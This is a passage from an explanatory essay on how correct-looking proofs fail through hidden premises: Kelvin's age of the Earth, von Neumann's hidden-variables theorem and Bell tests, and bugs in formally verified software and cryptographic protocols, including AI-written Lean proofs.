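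A different thickness of lid would give a different age, so Perry had not measured the age of the Earth. But to refute Kelvin's upper limit, he only needed another reasonable model that fitted the same measurements and allowed a much older Earth. Perry was not quite the first to see the problem. According to Davies (2007), in *Thermal Evolution of the Mantle*, the clergyman Osmond Fisher pointed out in 1881 that a partly fluid interior would let heat escape from much greater depths.

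Kelvin knew about convection, and wrote in his 1862 paper that currents in a liquid carry far more heat than conduction does, but he thought the Earth had solidified before the cooling he modelled began. Experiments had shown that molten granite and slate shrink by about 20% when they freeze, so he reasoned that any early crust should have broken up and sunk, and the Earth should have filled with solid rock from the bottom. He had also calculated that the Earth as a whole was more rigid than glass, and probably more rigid than steel.

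The Earth is about that rigid when the tides pull on it, but over millions of years the mantle, the 2,900 kilometres of rock between the crust and the core, flows. Even a slow flow is enough to ruin the calculation. In 100 million years, conduction draws heat from only about the outer 100 kilometres, and rock that rises one millimetre a year travels that far in the same time. Nobody in 1862 could have measured such slow movement deep underground. The Earth was approximately rigid by every test available to Kelvin, but his conclusion holds only if it is almost exactly rigid. His derivation therefore meets Duhem's condition for T, k and G but not for rigidity.

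Kelvin himself had a demonstration of a material that is stiff over short times but yields over long ones. He floated corks on water in a glass cylinder, covered them with a layer of shoemaker's wax, and put bullets on top. Nothing seemed to happen at first, but after a year the corks were at the top and the bullets at the bottom. He used this to illustrate the ether, the medium that physicists thought carried light, which had to behave the same way. Perry alluded to the demonstration when he granted that rock "is not like cobbler's wax", but he pointed out that passages in mines slowly close up, that strata wrinkle, and that a billion years is a long time.

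Kelvin instead answered Perry's other suggestion, that rock might conduct heat better when hot, which was easy to test. Perry had used this, along with changes in heat capacity and density, to get an age 1,300 times Kelvin's. Kelvin's letter reports measurements in which the conductivity of basalt and marble barely changed with temperature, while that of rock salt, quartz and anhydrite fell. He was right about conductivity, but the measurements had no bearing on whether rock flows. *On the Age of the World* (1895), an article in the *Geological Magazine*, nevertheless took them as nearly conclusive against Perry's conductivity hypothesis and told geologists that they now had even less time than before.

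### The usual story about radioactivity

Many accounts blame Kelvin's error on his ignorance of radioactivity. In 1903 Pierre Curie and Albert Laborde found that radioactive decay releases heat. The next year Ernest Rutherford said, in a lecture Kelvin attended, that this heat removed the limit on the Earth's age. Rutherford often retold the story, and it became the standard explanation.

When England and colleagues test it by adding only radioactive heat to Kelvin's model, the calculated age hardly changes. Radioactive decay supplies about 2 × 10¹³ watts, roughly half of the heat now leaving the Earth, but that heat is spread through the whole mantle. Conduction could bring up only the part released in the outer 100 kilometres, about 5% of the mantle's volume. The geophysicist David Stevenson (2010), in *A broader picture of Rutherford's geophysicists*, adds that an Earth with no radioactivity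 would very probably still convect.

| Change to Kelvin's calculation | Age it gives or allows |
|---|---|
| None | 98 million years |
| Initial temperature 10% higher | 119 million years |
| Gradient 10% lower | 121 million years |
| Modern values for all three numbers | 24–96 million years |
| Radioactive heat added, conduction only | almost unchanged |
| Convecting interior under a 50 km lid | up to 2–3 billion years |

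Kelvin's assumption that the Earth had no undiscovered source of heat was still false, and the error matters a great deal in a model where the interior moves. In Davies's models, convection brings up heat from throughout the mantle, and after the first half-billion years the Earth's heat loss roughly follows the slow decline in radioactivity. But if Kelvin had corrected only this assumption, he would have got almost the same wrong answer.

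Kelvin had a second argument, based on the Sun. He calculated that if the Sun got its energy from its own matter falling together, it had probably shone for less than 100 million years and almost certainly for less than 500 million. King thought the agreement between the ages of the Earth and the Sun strengthened the physicists' case. This was reasonable, since the two estimates rested on different physics, but both were wrong, for different reasons. The Sun runs on nuclear fusion, which physicists did not recognise until the 1930s. Stacey (2000), in *Kelvin's age of the Earth paradox revisited*, argues that the Earth calculation would have carried little weight without the solar one. On that view, even if Perry had won completely, the limit on the Sun's age would still have left geologists short of time.

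### Huxley's mill

The biologist Thomas Henry Huxley replied to Kelvin in February 1869, as president of the Geological Society of London. In *Geological Reform* (Huxley, 1869), he accepted Kelvin's mathematics and compared mathematics to a beautifully made mill, which can grind as finely as anyone likes, but "what you get out depends upon what you put in". He wrote that no amount of formulae will get a definite result out of loose data, just as no mill will get wheat flour out of pea pods.

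Huxley made this comparison while discussing another of Kelvin's arguments, about how far the tides had slowed the Earth's rotation. The data for that argument were loose, because melting polar ice and falling meteors could also change the rate of spin. The cooling argument had decent data. Huxley raised a better objection to it a few pages later, when he asked whether the Earth was "nothing but a cooling mass". The alternatives he offered, chemical reactions at depth and changes in the atmosphere, turned out not to be the answer. But his question was about the model, so more accurate temperature measurements could not have settled it.

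Geologists also had evidence from the thickness of the rocks. In 1859 Charles Darwin had put the age of the Weald, a district of southern England, at 300 million years. The historian Frank James explains that Kelvin's arguments threatened this figure. Huxley was less concerned. He assumed 100,000 feet of strata containing traces of life, which would have built up at 1/83 of an inch a year over 100 million years, and he saw nothing impossible in that rate. If geologists had to shorten their timescale, he said, biologists would just have to accept faster evolution.

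This became harder to accept as Kelvin's estimate shrank. At 24 million years, the same strata would have had to form four times as fast, and Geikie (1902) still thought the geological evidence put the earliest life not much less than 100 million years ago. According to *Geological Time*, a July 1895 report in New Zealand's Tuapeka Times, Perry went back to the physics because of the united testimony of geologists and biologists.

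The geologists' evidence was rough. In *Of Geological Dynamics* (1869), Kelvin fairly asked what calculation they had based their opinion on that cooling made no practical difference. England and colleagues point out that geologists' own estimates of the Earth's age were as wrong as Kelvin's, and often more so. But slow-forming strata could still be a good reason to suspect a mistake in the physics, even if they could not show where it was. The Earth's age was eventually determined from the decay of uranium into lead, which Clair Patterson used in 1956 to date meteorites and link the Earth's age to theirs. Most geologists did not accept that the mantle moves until the 1960s, with the theory of plate tectonics.

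Geophysicists still use Kelvin's model for the ocean floor. New floor forms hot at underwater ridges and cools as it moves away. Treating it as a uniform slab that loses heat by conduction accounts well for the depth of most of the seabed. Close to the ridges, the measured temperature gradients are lower than the model predicts because seawater circulating through the rock carries heat away, and geophysicists use the difference to estimate how much water flows through. The model also fails for floor older than about 80 or 90 million years. Stevenson notes that Kelvin's estimate of tens of millions of years is roughly the typical age of the ocean floor, and a reasonable estimate of how long heat takes to conduct through the Earth's outer layer. The mantle beneath has turned over many times since the Earth formed, so that figure is unrelated to the planet's age.

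## Von Neumann's theorem against hidden variables: a definition that required too much

In 1932 the mathematician John von Neumann published a theorem about quantum mechanics, the physics of atoms and smaller particles. Some physicists read it as a proof that chance is built into nature. Its critics accept the mathematics but object to a premise about what it means to add two quantities that nobody can measure at the same time.

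### Could the randomness be ignorance?

Quantum mechanics usually predicts only probabilities. For example, electrons have a property called spin, and measuring it along any direction gives either +1 or −1 in suitable units. Suppose a laboratory prepares many electrons so that measuring along one direction always gives +1. Along a direction at an angle θ to that one, a fraction ½(1 + cos θ) of the electrons will give +1 and the rest −1, so the average is cos θ. Nothing in the theory explains why one electron gives +1 and the next gives −1.

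A gas also looks random to anyone who can't follow its molecules, and von Neumann noted that physicists had made great progress by explaining gases through unseen facts about the molecules. Perhaps identically prepared electrons also differ in some unknown way that determines every measurement result. Physicists call such unknown facts hidden variables. Sorting the electrons by their hidden variables would give groups in which every electron gives the same result for any given measurement. Von Neumann called these groups dispersion-free and asked whether mixing them could produce the statistics of quantum mechanics.

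### The theorem and its main premise

Quantum mechanics represents each measurable quantity by an operator, which for spin is a two-by-two table of numbers. From the operator, physicists can calculate which results are possible. Von Neumann wanted to assume as little of the theory as he could, so he started from four premises, which Mermin and Schack (2018), in *Homer nodded*, set out one by one. The important one here is B′:

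Exp(aR + bS) = a Exp(R) + b Exp(S).

Exp is the average over a group of systems, R and S are any two physical quantities, and a and b are ordinary numbers. The rule applies even if nobody can measure R and S together. Two other premises are that each quantity has exactly one operator, and that the operator for R + S is the sum of the operators for R and S. The fourth premise is that averages exist, and that a quantity that cannot be negative does not have a negative average.

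Von Neumann derived the standard quantum rule for calculating averages from these premises. Under that rule, the average of a yes-or-no quantity (1 for yes, 0 for no) changes smoothly as a physicist gradually adjusts the apparatus to measure a different quantity. In a dispersion-free group, the average would always be exactly 0 or 1, so it could change only by jumping. Dispersion-free groups therefore cannot satisfy all four premises.

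John Bell's *On the Problem of Hidden Variables in Quantum Mechanics* (1966) gives the standard example. Measuring an electron's spin along either of two perpendicular directions, x and y, gives +1 or −1. The sum of the two spin operators is √2 times the operator for spin along the diagonal between them, so measuring the sum gives √2 or −√2 (about ±1.41). In a dispersion-free group, the average of a quantity is the value that every electron has, so B′ requires the values to add up. But two values that are each +1 or −1 can only add up to 2, 0 or −2.

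For ordinary quantum states, the averages do add up. If a laboratory prepares electrons to give +1 along the diagonal, the average is 0.71 along x and 0.71 along y, and a measurement of the sum always gives 1.41. This can happen because the sum is measured in a separate experiment, with the magnet turned to the diagonal, rather than by measuring x and y and adding the results. Von Neumann knew this, and his own example was an electron in an atom, whose energy is the sum of a term that depends on its momentum and a term that depends on its position. Physicists can't measure both terms at once, so they work out the energy from the frequency of the light the atom gives off.

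### Hermann's objection

Grete Hermann, a German physicist and philosopher, wrote a criticism of the proof within a year or so and published a revised version in an essay on the foundations of quantum mechanics. Hermann (1935) argued that the proof "stands or falls" with B′. The rule is trivial for quantities that can be measured together. For other quantities, it follows from the quantum formalism, but only for groups of systems that share a quantum state and have not been sorted any further. If somebody discovered a new feature and used it to pick out a subgroup, the formalism would give no reason for averages to still add up there. Anyone who assumes that they do has assumed what the proof was supposed to show, that no new feature could affect the results.

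*Von Neumann's Impossibility Proof* (Dieks, 2018) describes what happened to this criticism. Niels Bohr, Werner Heisenberg and Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, all defenders of the standard view of quantum mechanics, read the 1933 manuscript. Von Weizsäcker replied for the group and conceded at once that the mathematics alone could not rule out hidden variables, but he thought that physical arguments could. After long discussions with Heisenberg, Hermann agreed that there was no point in looking for hidden variables. The 1935 essay came out in a little-known philosophical series, and the four-page summary in a leading science journal left out von Neumann's proof altogether, so Dieks finds it unsurprising that few physicists noticed the criticism.

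### Bohm's counterexample

In *A Suggested Interpretation of the Quantum Theory in Terms of "Hidden" Variables*, the American physicist David Bohm (1952) presented a hidden-variable theory of the kind the theorem had seemed to forbid. In it, a particle always has a definite position, and a wave guides its motion. The starting positions fix the result of every measurement, but nobody can know them precisely enough to predict it. With suitable assumptions about how the positions are distributed, the theory gives the same predictions as ordinary quantum mechanics.

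In Bohm's theory, many measurements do not reveal a property that the particle already had. Bohm considered a particle trapped between two walls. It can be standing still, yet a measurement of its momentum will find it moving, because the apparatus changes the wave and the wave then pushes the particle. Since the result depends partly on the apparatus, the results of three different experiments need not add up. Bohm wrote that von Neumann had considered only "an excessively narrow class of hidden parameters".

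The French physicist Louis de Broglie had proposed a similar theory in 1927, five years before von Neumann published his theorem, so a rough version of the counterexample already existed. De Broglie set the theory aside after other physicists objected. He returned to it after Bohm's papers and, Dieks reports, admitted that he had overrated the theorem's scope. In the 1982 article *On the Impossible Pilot Wave*, Bell asked why von Neumann had not considered de Broglie's theory, and why people went on producing impossibility proofs after 1952.

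### Bell's model of one spin

A counterexample shows that a proof does not cover every case, but it doesn't show which premise fails. Bell thought that even Bohm had misidentified the problem when he suggested that a theory could escape the theorem only by including hidden variables in the apparatus as well as in the particle. To show otherwise, Bell devised a much simpler theory for the spin of a single particle.

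Each particle carries a number λ, equally likely to be anywhere between −½ and ½. If the direction of measurement is at an angle θ of less than 90° to the direction of preparation, the result is +1 when λ is greater than −½ cos θ, and −1 otherwise. This gives +1 for a fraction ½(1 + cos θ) of the particles, which is exactly what quantum mechanics predicts. If a laboratory prepares particles along the diagonal between x and y, the model gives these results:

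| Value of λ | Share of particles | Spin along x | Spin along y | x and y results added | Sum as measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| above −0.354 | 85.4% | +1 | +1 | 2 | 1.41 |
| below −0.354 | 14.6% | −1 | −1 | −2 | 1.41 |
| Average | | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

The values in the last two columns differ for every particle but have the same average. Only the averages have to match quantum mechanics, because experimenters cannot sort particles by λ. Bell wrote that additivity is "a quite peculiar property of quantum mechanical states", and there was no reason to require it of each hidden state.

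Bell used the model to test von Neumann's definition. He gave λ no physical meaning and did not think that electrons work this way. Von Neumann's question, in ordinary words, was whether extra facts could fix every result and still reproduce the quantum statistics. For one spin, Bell's model does both, but it fails the formal version of the question, so the formal version excluded something that the original question allowed. When a definition requires too much, it becomes easy to prove that nothing satisfies it, and people may take that as proof that the thing itself is impossible. The unsafe lift described earlier is the opposite case, because the engineer's definition of safety required so little that a lift that traps its passengers could satisfy it.

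Bell then found a similar fault in a stronger proof. Using work by the mathematician Andrew Gleason, he showed that dispersion-free states are impossible for any system more complicated than a single electron spin, even if averages must add up only for quantities that can be measured together. But the proof also assumes, without stating it, that a measurement gives the same result whatever else the physicist measures at the same time. Measuring different things alongside it requires different apparatus, and in a theory like Bohm's the apparatus affects the result. Bell concluded that the danger had been in the implicit assumptions, not the explicit ones.

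### What did von Neumann claim?

In 1988 Bell told a magazine that the proof was "not merely false but *foolish*". Since then some philosophers and physicists have defended von Neumann.

Bub (2010), in *Von Neumann's 'No Hidden Variables' Proof*, argues that Bell misread B′. If R and S cannot be measured together, "R + S" has no meaning until it is defined. According to Bub, von Neumann defined it as the quantity whose average in every group is the sum of the averages of R and S. Since a stipulative definition cannot be false, the premise that can fail is that the summed operator represents this quantity. Bell's model contains such a quantity, with the values 2 and −2 in the table, but the magnet on the diagonal measures something else.

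Dieks agrees, and adds that von Neumann claimed only that a hidden-variable theory would have to give up the link between quantities and operators, not that he had excluded every such theory. In a passage Dieks translates, von Neumann called it "an exaggeration" to say that causality was finished for good, and allowed that quantum mechanics might turn out to be false.

Mermin and Schack reply that von Neumann's premises already define the sum another way, as the quantity that the summed operator represents. Under that definition, B′ is a substantial claim, and it can fail in the hidden subgroups without affecting ordinary quantum mechanics. Von Neumann overlooked this possibility and blamed the premises about operators instead, so he concluded that quantum mechanics "would have to be objectively false" before anyone could replace its statistical description. Mermin and Schack think Bell was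 entitled to call this silly.

The two sides agree on more than their tone suggests. Both definitions of the sum are equivalent for ordinary quantum states, but the theorem shows that they must differ in a hidden-variable theory. Neither side thinks the theorem rules out Bohm's theory. Turning B′ into a definition does not establish the stronger conclusion either, because the doubt then moves to the premise about operators, just as the student in the parable about Socrates moved the doubt from one premise to the other by redefining "human".

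Von Neumann's intent is harder to settle. His cautious remarks support Dieks. But he also wrote, in the English edition, that "the established results of quantum mechanics can never be re-derived" with hidden parameters, and Bohm re-derived them. That sentence is defensible only if the established results include the operator formalism. Golub and Lamoreaux (2024), in *A retrospective review of von Neumann's analysis of hidden variables*, blame part of the confusion on translation. In one passage of the English edition, von Neumann promises to "prove" something about hidden parameters, but the German verb, *prüfen*, means to examine or test. They admit this cannot explain Hermann's reading, since she used the German original. They side with von Neumann, as does *von Neumann's Theorem Revisited* (2021).

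Whatever von Neumann meant, some physicists did treat the question of hidden variables as closed. Bell's paper quotes two who wrote in 1963 that the proof had given "an early and rather decisive answer". The popular account of the theorem's history also has problems. *Provability of Consistency* (2026), a logic paper that uses the theorem as a cautionary precedent, quotes Dieks's summary of the standard history as though Dieks believed it, but he wrote the summary in order to reject it.

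### Bell's own theorem

While studying Bohm's theory, Bell noticed that a magnet acting on one particle could instantly change the path of another particle far away. He wondered whether every hidden-variable theory had to allow this, and suggested looking for an impossibility proof that replaced the arbitrary premises with locality, the condition that distant systems do not influence each other instantly. He soon found one and published it in *On the Einstein Podolsky Rosen Paradox* (Bell 1964). His earlier paper, which had suggested the search, appeared two years later because of a misfiled manuscript and unreturned mail, according to APS's *John Stewart Bell Quietly Rings in New Era of Quantum Theory*.

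A later version of the theorem, which experimenters often use, is easy to prove. Two distant stations, A and B, each receive one particle from a pair. Each station chooses at random between two settings and records +1 or −1. Suppose that each particle already has a definite answer for either setting, and that the choice made at one station cannot affect the answer at the other. Call the answers A₁, A₂, B₁ and B₂. For any pair of particles,

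A₁B₁ + A₁B₂ + A₂B₁ − A₂B₂ = A₁(B₁ + B₂) + A₂(B₁ − B₂).

B₁ and B₂ are either equal or opposite, so one of the brackets is 0 and the other is 2 or −2. The expression is therefore always 2 or −2, and its average over many pairs, S, cannot be more than 2. Quantum mechanics predicts that S can reach 2√2, about 2.83, for suitably prepared pairs.

Bell's proof also combines quantities that nobody can measure together, since each station can use only one setting at a time. But experimenters can find the sum by measuring the average of each of the four products on a different set of pairs and adding the four averages. If the settings are random, each set is a fair sample of all the pairs, so a total above 2 counts against the premises. People can check this without agreeing on what the hidden variables might be. No one could test von Neumann's B′ this way, because they would have to sort particles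 by variables that are hidden.

Physicists began running such tests in the 1970s, and the results favoured quantum mechanics, but every experiment before 2015 needed extra assumptions. In some, a signal travelling no faster than light could have carried information about one station's setting to the other in time to affect the result there. In others, the detectors missed many particles, and the experimenters had to assume that the detected ones were typical.

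In *Experimental loophole-free violation of a Bell inequality using entangled electron spins* (2015), Hensen, Bernien and colleagues removed both problems at once. They used single electrons in two diamonds 1,280 metres apart on the campus of Delft University of Technology. Light takes 4.27 microseconds to cover that distance, and each station chose its setting and finished its measurement in about 4.18 microseconds. A third laboratory between them signalled when a pair was ready, and the team counted every trial that followed a signal, so they did not have to assume that the detected pairs were typical. In 220 hours they completed 245 trials and found S = 2.42, with a standard error of 0.20.

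The result can be described as a game. A trial counts as a win if the two stations' outputs match, unless both stations use their second setting, when it counts as a win if the outputs differ. Under Bell's premises, at most 75% of trials can be wins on average, or about 184 out of 245. The Delft experiment with electrons recorded 196 wins in 245 trials.

By the simplest analysis, a theory that obeyed Bell's premises would do this well by luck at most 1.9% of the time. When Hensen and colleagues allowed for slightly predictable random numbers and for equipment that could adjust its behaviour based on all earlier trials, the figure rose to 3.9%. In Duhem's terms, the derivation is stable against small flaws in the random numbers, because they weaken the conclusion only slightly. A 3.9% chance is not negligible, and one experiment of this size would be thin evidence on its own. But *Loophole-free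 Bell test using electron spins in diamond* (2016), by the same team, reports that two other groups found violations with photons less than three months later.

These experiments count against theories in which particles have predetermined measurement results and nothing influences anything else faster than light. They do not rule out hidden-variable theories such as Bohm's, which allows faster-than-light influences.

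Hensen and colleagues also limit their result to theories in which the random number generators produce a free choice in time and an output is final once the electronics have recorded it. If some earlier event had fixed both the settings and the particles' answers, the four sets of pairs would not be fair samples and S could exceed 2. The Delft data exclude theories in which the settings were fixed up to 690 nanoseconds before the equipment recorded them. Experimenters could push that limit further back by moving the generators or by letting people choose the settings, but can't prove that nothing fixed the choices even earlier.

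## Verified software: how programs with proofs have failed

Formal verification means proving, usually with a computer checking each step, that a program or chip design meets its specification, a precise statement of what it must or must not do. Programs are better suited to proof than planets or electrons because a program is already written in an exact language. Even so, programs with correct proofs have crashed, given wrong answers and exposed private data. The causes have mostly been in the trusted base, which is everything assumed correct without proof, such as the specification, the hardware, the tools and any unverified code.

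### A sorting program

Suppose a programmer wants to prove that a program sorts lists of numbers, and specifies that no number in the output may be smaller than the one before it. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has no numbers in the wrong order. To rule this out, the programmer can also require the output to contain the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times.

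A program that meets the improved specification takes the numbers one at a time and inserts each into its proper place in a second list. The proof shows that, at every step, the second list is in order and contains exactly the numbers taken so far. This is true at the start, when the list is empty, and each insertion keeps it true. Once all the numbers have been taken, the second list is in order and contains exactly the original numbers, as the specification requires. The proof covers every possible list, which no amount of testing could do.

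Jon Bentley's *Programming Pearls* (1986) proves the correctness of binary search, which finds an item in a sorted list by repeatedly looking at the middle of what remains. To find the middle, the program adds the positions of the two ends and halves the sum. The proof is correct for whole numbers, but it assumes that the list fits in memory and that the computer's arithmetic works like ordinary arithmetic. Java's standard integers stop at 2,147,483,647, and a larger sum wraps round to a negative number. In 2006 Joshua Bloch, who had written Java's version, reported that it failed for this reason on lists of more than about a billion items. The bug had been in Java's library for about nine years.

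A failed attempt at a proof can also reveal a bug. In 2015 Stijn de Gouw and colleagues tried to verify Java's standard sorting routine and got stuck. They used the point where the proof failed to work out how to build a list that made the routine crash.

### The dispute over program proofs

Computer scientists argued about the value of proofs about programs long before they had many to examine. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis pointed out that mathematicians come to trust a theorem because other mathematicians read the proof, simplify it and use the result. They argued that proofs about programs are so long and dull that nobody would do this for them, and mistakes would survive. They added that the requirements for a program start as an informal idea, so the step from that idea to a formal specification cannot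 be a formal proof.

Computers can now check proofs, which largely answers the first objection. Lean, a programming language in which people also write proofs, checks every step of a proof with a short piece of code that Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, call a small trusted kernel. The kernel works the same way however dull the proof is and whoever wrote it. But it can't check whether a specification matches an informal idea.

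Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher of computing, gave more emphasis to the second objection in *The Limits of Correctness* (1985). On 5 October 1960, an American early-warning radar in Greenland reported a large number of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The officers who met to assess the threat doubted it, partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. The radar had detected the rising moon, which its designers had not expected to reflect the signal.

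Smith argued that a program deals with the world through a model, and the radar's model left out the moon. Verification compares the program with a specification written in terms of the same model. A proof that the radar's software handled every echo as specified would not have helped if the specification left out echoes from the moon. Smith therefore thought it misleading to say that such proofs establish "correctness", because they show only that two descriptions, the program and the specification, are consistent. Proofs about AI systems that act in the physical world have the same limitation.

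The argument became bitter after the philosopher James Fetzer published *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). Fetzer accepted proofs about algorithms, which are abstract, but said that a running program is a physical process and that only observation can show what one will do. He wrote that verification "is not even a theoretical possibility" as a completely reliable way to guarantee a program's performance. Ten computer scientists replied in a letter that the article was "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" and distorted the aims of their field.

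Fetzer was right about running programs, and Einstein had said much the same about geometry. But no engineering is completely reliable, and engineers still calculate whether a bridge will stand. The logician Jon Barwise took roughly this view in 1989, treating program verification as applied mathematics, which is always about a model of the real system. John Dobson and Brian Randell, in *Program Verification: Public Image and Private Reality* (1989), worried more that specialists understood these limits but their customers did not.

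### VIPER

They soon had an example in VIPER, a microprocessor that the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment, a British Ministry of Defence laboratory, designed in the 1980s for uses where a failure could kill people. Its engineers described the chip at four levels of detail, from a top-level specification of what each instruction should do, through two intermediate descriptions, to the circuit. The plan was to show that each level agreed with the one above.

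Avra Cohn, a computer scientist at Cambridge, did the main proofs with the HOL proof assistant. She proved that the first intermediate description agreed with the top-level specification, then did part of the work of connecting the second. The laboratory's engineers checked the circuit against the second description with a large set of simulations rather than a proof.

In *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification* (1989), Cohn explained that even if all this work were finished, nobody could prove that the top-level specification expresses what the designers intended, or that the lowest-level description fits the physical chip. Logic applies to descriptions, and neither an intention nor a chip is a description, so someone has to judge whether they match. She warned that the word "verified" could give people a false sense of security.

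The chip's promoters were less careful and advertised it as proved to meet its specification. Charter Technologies, which had bought a licence to sell VIPER technology, sued the Ministry of Defence in 1991, saying the claims about the proof had misled it. Charter went into liquidation before a court could rule on what counts as a proof.

### Looking for bugs in verified programs

Researchers later tested verified programs for errors. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), by Xuejun Yang and colleagues, tested compilers, which translate source code into instructions for a processor. Their tool, Csmith, generated random programs in the language C, avoiding those whose meaning the C standard leaves open. They compiled each program with several compilers and ran the results. If the outputs differed, at least one compiler had translated the program incorrectly. Over three years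 they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, and every compiler they tested silently produced wrong code at least once.

One of them was CompCert, which comes with a machine-checked proof that the compiled program behaves like the source program. *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025), a post from the team behind the verified programming language Dafny, puts the proof at eight times the length of the compiler. Csmith found wrong-code errors in CompCert, but in an early stage of the compiler that the proof did not yet cover. It also exposed a gap in the proof's description of the PowerPC processor. The description did not limit the size of a number that has to fit into 16 bits, so CompCert sometimes produced instructions that no PowerPC processor could run.

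Yang and colleagues then spent about six years of processor time testing a 2011 version of CompCert with Csmith and found no wrong code. This is good evidence that the proof made a difference, because Csmith had found errors in the corresponding part of every other compiler they tested. The evidence covers only the features of C that Csmith uses.

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems that keep data consistent across several computers, in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017). They reviewed and tested the code and found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers while others caused wrong results. Eleven were in the shim layer, the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. Three were in specifications, and two were in the tools that check the proofs. Bugs in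 those tools are especially worrying because they can let an incorrect program pass verification.

The study also found no mistakes in the verified protocols, the rules by which the computers coordinate, although Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months looking specifically for them. Protocols are the hardest part of such a system to get right, since messages can arrive late, twice or never. In *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, a reply on a system safety mailing list, Faria (2017) called a summary of the study a bit misleading because it left out this result.

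Lecture notes from MIT's *Study of correctness of verified systems* point out that a specification can guarantee too little or too much, for example about whether a request runs at most once. If a customer sends £50 and the bank's server never receives a confirmation, the server may send the request again. A specification that requires only that all the computers record the same balance would be met even if they all deducted £100.

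All 16 bugs were in the trusted base, so people could find them by testing a fairly small amount of code. Fonseca and colleagues built a toolkit for this testing, and it detected 13 of the 16 bugs automatically.

### Security proofs and Wi-Fi

In cryptography, "provably secure" usually describes a conditional result. A cryptographer first defines what counts as breaking a scheme, often as a game in which an attacker may ask for certain information and wins by, for example, telling which of two messages someone encrypted. The proof then shows how to use any winning strategy to solve a mathematical problem, so nobody can win the game if that problem is too hard for anyone to solve.

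All three parts of this argument have failed in practice. Akiko Inoue and colleagues showed in *Cryptanalysis of OCB2* (2019) that attackers could forge messages under OCB2, an internationally standardized encryption method with a published security proof. The 2004 proof contained a mistake that went unnoticed for 14 years. In 2022 Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru solved the mathematical problem behind SIKE, a method meant to resist quantum computers. Their attack took about an hour on one processor core for the smallest proposed key size. The US standards agency had picked SIKE for further study weeks earlier.

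The Wi-Fi attack known as KRACK exploited a gap in a proof's definition of security. When a phone joins a protected network, it and the access point exchange four messages to agree on a fresh key. In 2005 Changhua He and colleagues proved that this handshake keeps the key secret and that each side knows whom it is talking to. In *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (2017), Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens showed how to read traffic on many devices without learning the key, and they noted that their attacks did not contradict the theorem.

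The proof did not model what a device does with the key afterwards. A device encrypts each message m by combining it with a stream of bits, s, that depends on the key and a packet counter. The operation is XOR, written ⊕, which gives 0 where two bits match and 1 where they differ. If a device uses the same stream for two messages, then

(m₁ ⊕ s) ⊕ (m₂ ⊕ s) = m₁ ⊕ m₂.

When two messages encrypted with the same stream are combined, the stream cancels out, and anyone who can guess one message can work out the other. The counter prevents this as long as it never repeats under the same key. But to handle lost messages, the Wi-Fi standard had the access point repeat part of the handshake, and on many devices this reinstalled the same key and reset the counter.

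Manufacturers could fix the problem with a software update that stops a device from installing a key it already uses. Cas Cremers and colleagues then extended the proof in *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* (2020). They included the counters and the installation of keys in their model because KRACK had already exploited them, and proved that the corrected protocol resists attacks of this kind.

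### A dispute over verified cryptography

In 2026 two companies disagreed about how much of libcrux, an encryption library, its proofs covered. Cryspen makes libcrux, and parts of it have machine-checked proofs. Kobeissi (2026), in *Verification Theatre*, lists thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library that escaped verification, and places nine of them in unverified code. In one, two versions of the code used different byte orders for a number, which caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. In another, the code omitted a check that the key-exchange standard requires. Kobeissi calls the line between proved and unproved code the "verification boundary", and argues that users had no clear way to tell where it was.

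Cryspen's reply, *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, says that the library is young and still a pre-release, and that several bugs had turned up in its codebase. The author admits introducing one of them, in fallback code that the computers used for testing never ran. But the post says that nobody had found a bug in the verified code. Kobeissi's company, Symbolic Software, answered with *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026). By then the dispute was also personal. Symbolic Software complains that Cryspen blocked its account, closed its proposed fixes and accused it of bad faith.

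It is not always obvious which code has been "verified". Cryspen's programmers write code in Rust, then use a tool called hax to translate it into F*, the language in which they do the proofs. Kobeissi (2026) reports in *Verification Facade* that the translation goes through 35 phases and that some of them distort properties that matter for security. If so, a theorem can be true of the F* version while the Rust version, which people run, has a flaw. Kobeissi's company competes for attention in the same field, but the nine bugs in unverified code fit what Fonseca and colleagues found nine years earlier.

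One way to avoid trusting a compiler is to prove things about the machine code it produces. The developers of seL4, an operating-system kernel, did this for RISC-V processors in 2021. *seL4 on RISC-V verified to binary code* (microkerneldude, 2021) explains that their earlier proofs about the C code left a risk that the compiler had a bug, or that its developers understood C differently from the kernel's developers. The new proofs removed that risk. In *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (October 2026), Leip announced a proof of this kind for a complete Linux program on x86 processors, which are found in most PCs. That proof depends on a mathematical description of the processor, which is hard to write because the instruction set is so complicated.

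Another way is to publish a list of what the proof leaves unchecked along with the theorem. The Ethereum Foundation did this for proofs about SP1, a system for showing that a program ran correctly. Its announcement lists what readers have to take on trust, including the official description of the processor, the tools that translate it into Lean, and the statements of the theorems.

### Proofs written by AI

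Until recently, proofs like CompCert's took experts years to write, so few programs had them. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expected AI to change this. It doesn't matter how many invalid proofs an AI model writes along the way, because the checker rejects them and the model tries again. In a March 2026 talk, Leo de Moura, the chief architect of Lean, said that an AI model had rewritten a widely used compression program in Lean and proved the new version correct for every possible input (de Moura 2026, *Lean*).

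The program, lean-zip, still had bugs. kirancodes' *Who watches the watchers* describes a 156-byte file whose header gives the size of its contents as several exabytes. Lean-zip crashed trying to reserve that much memory, whereas the ordinary unzip program rejects the file. The proofs cover compressing and decompressing data, but nobody had verified the code that reads the header.

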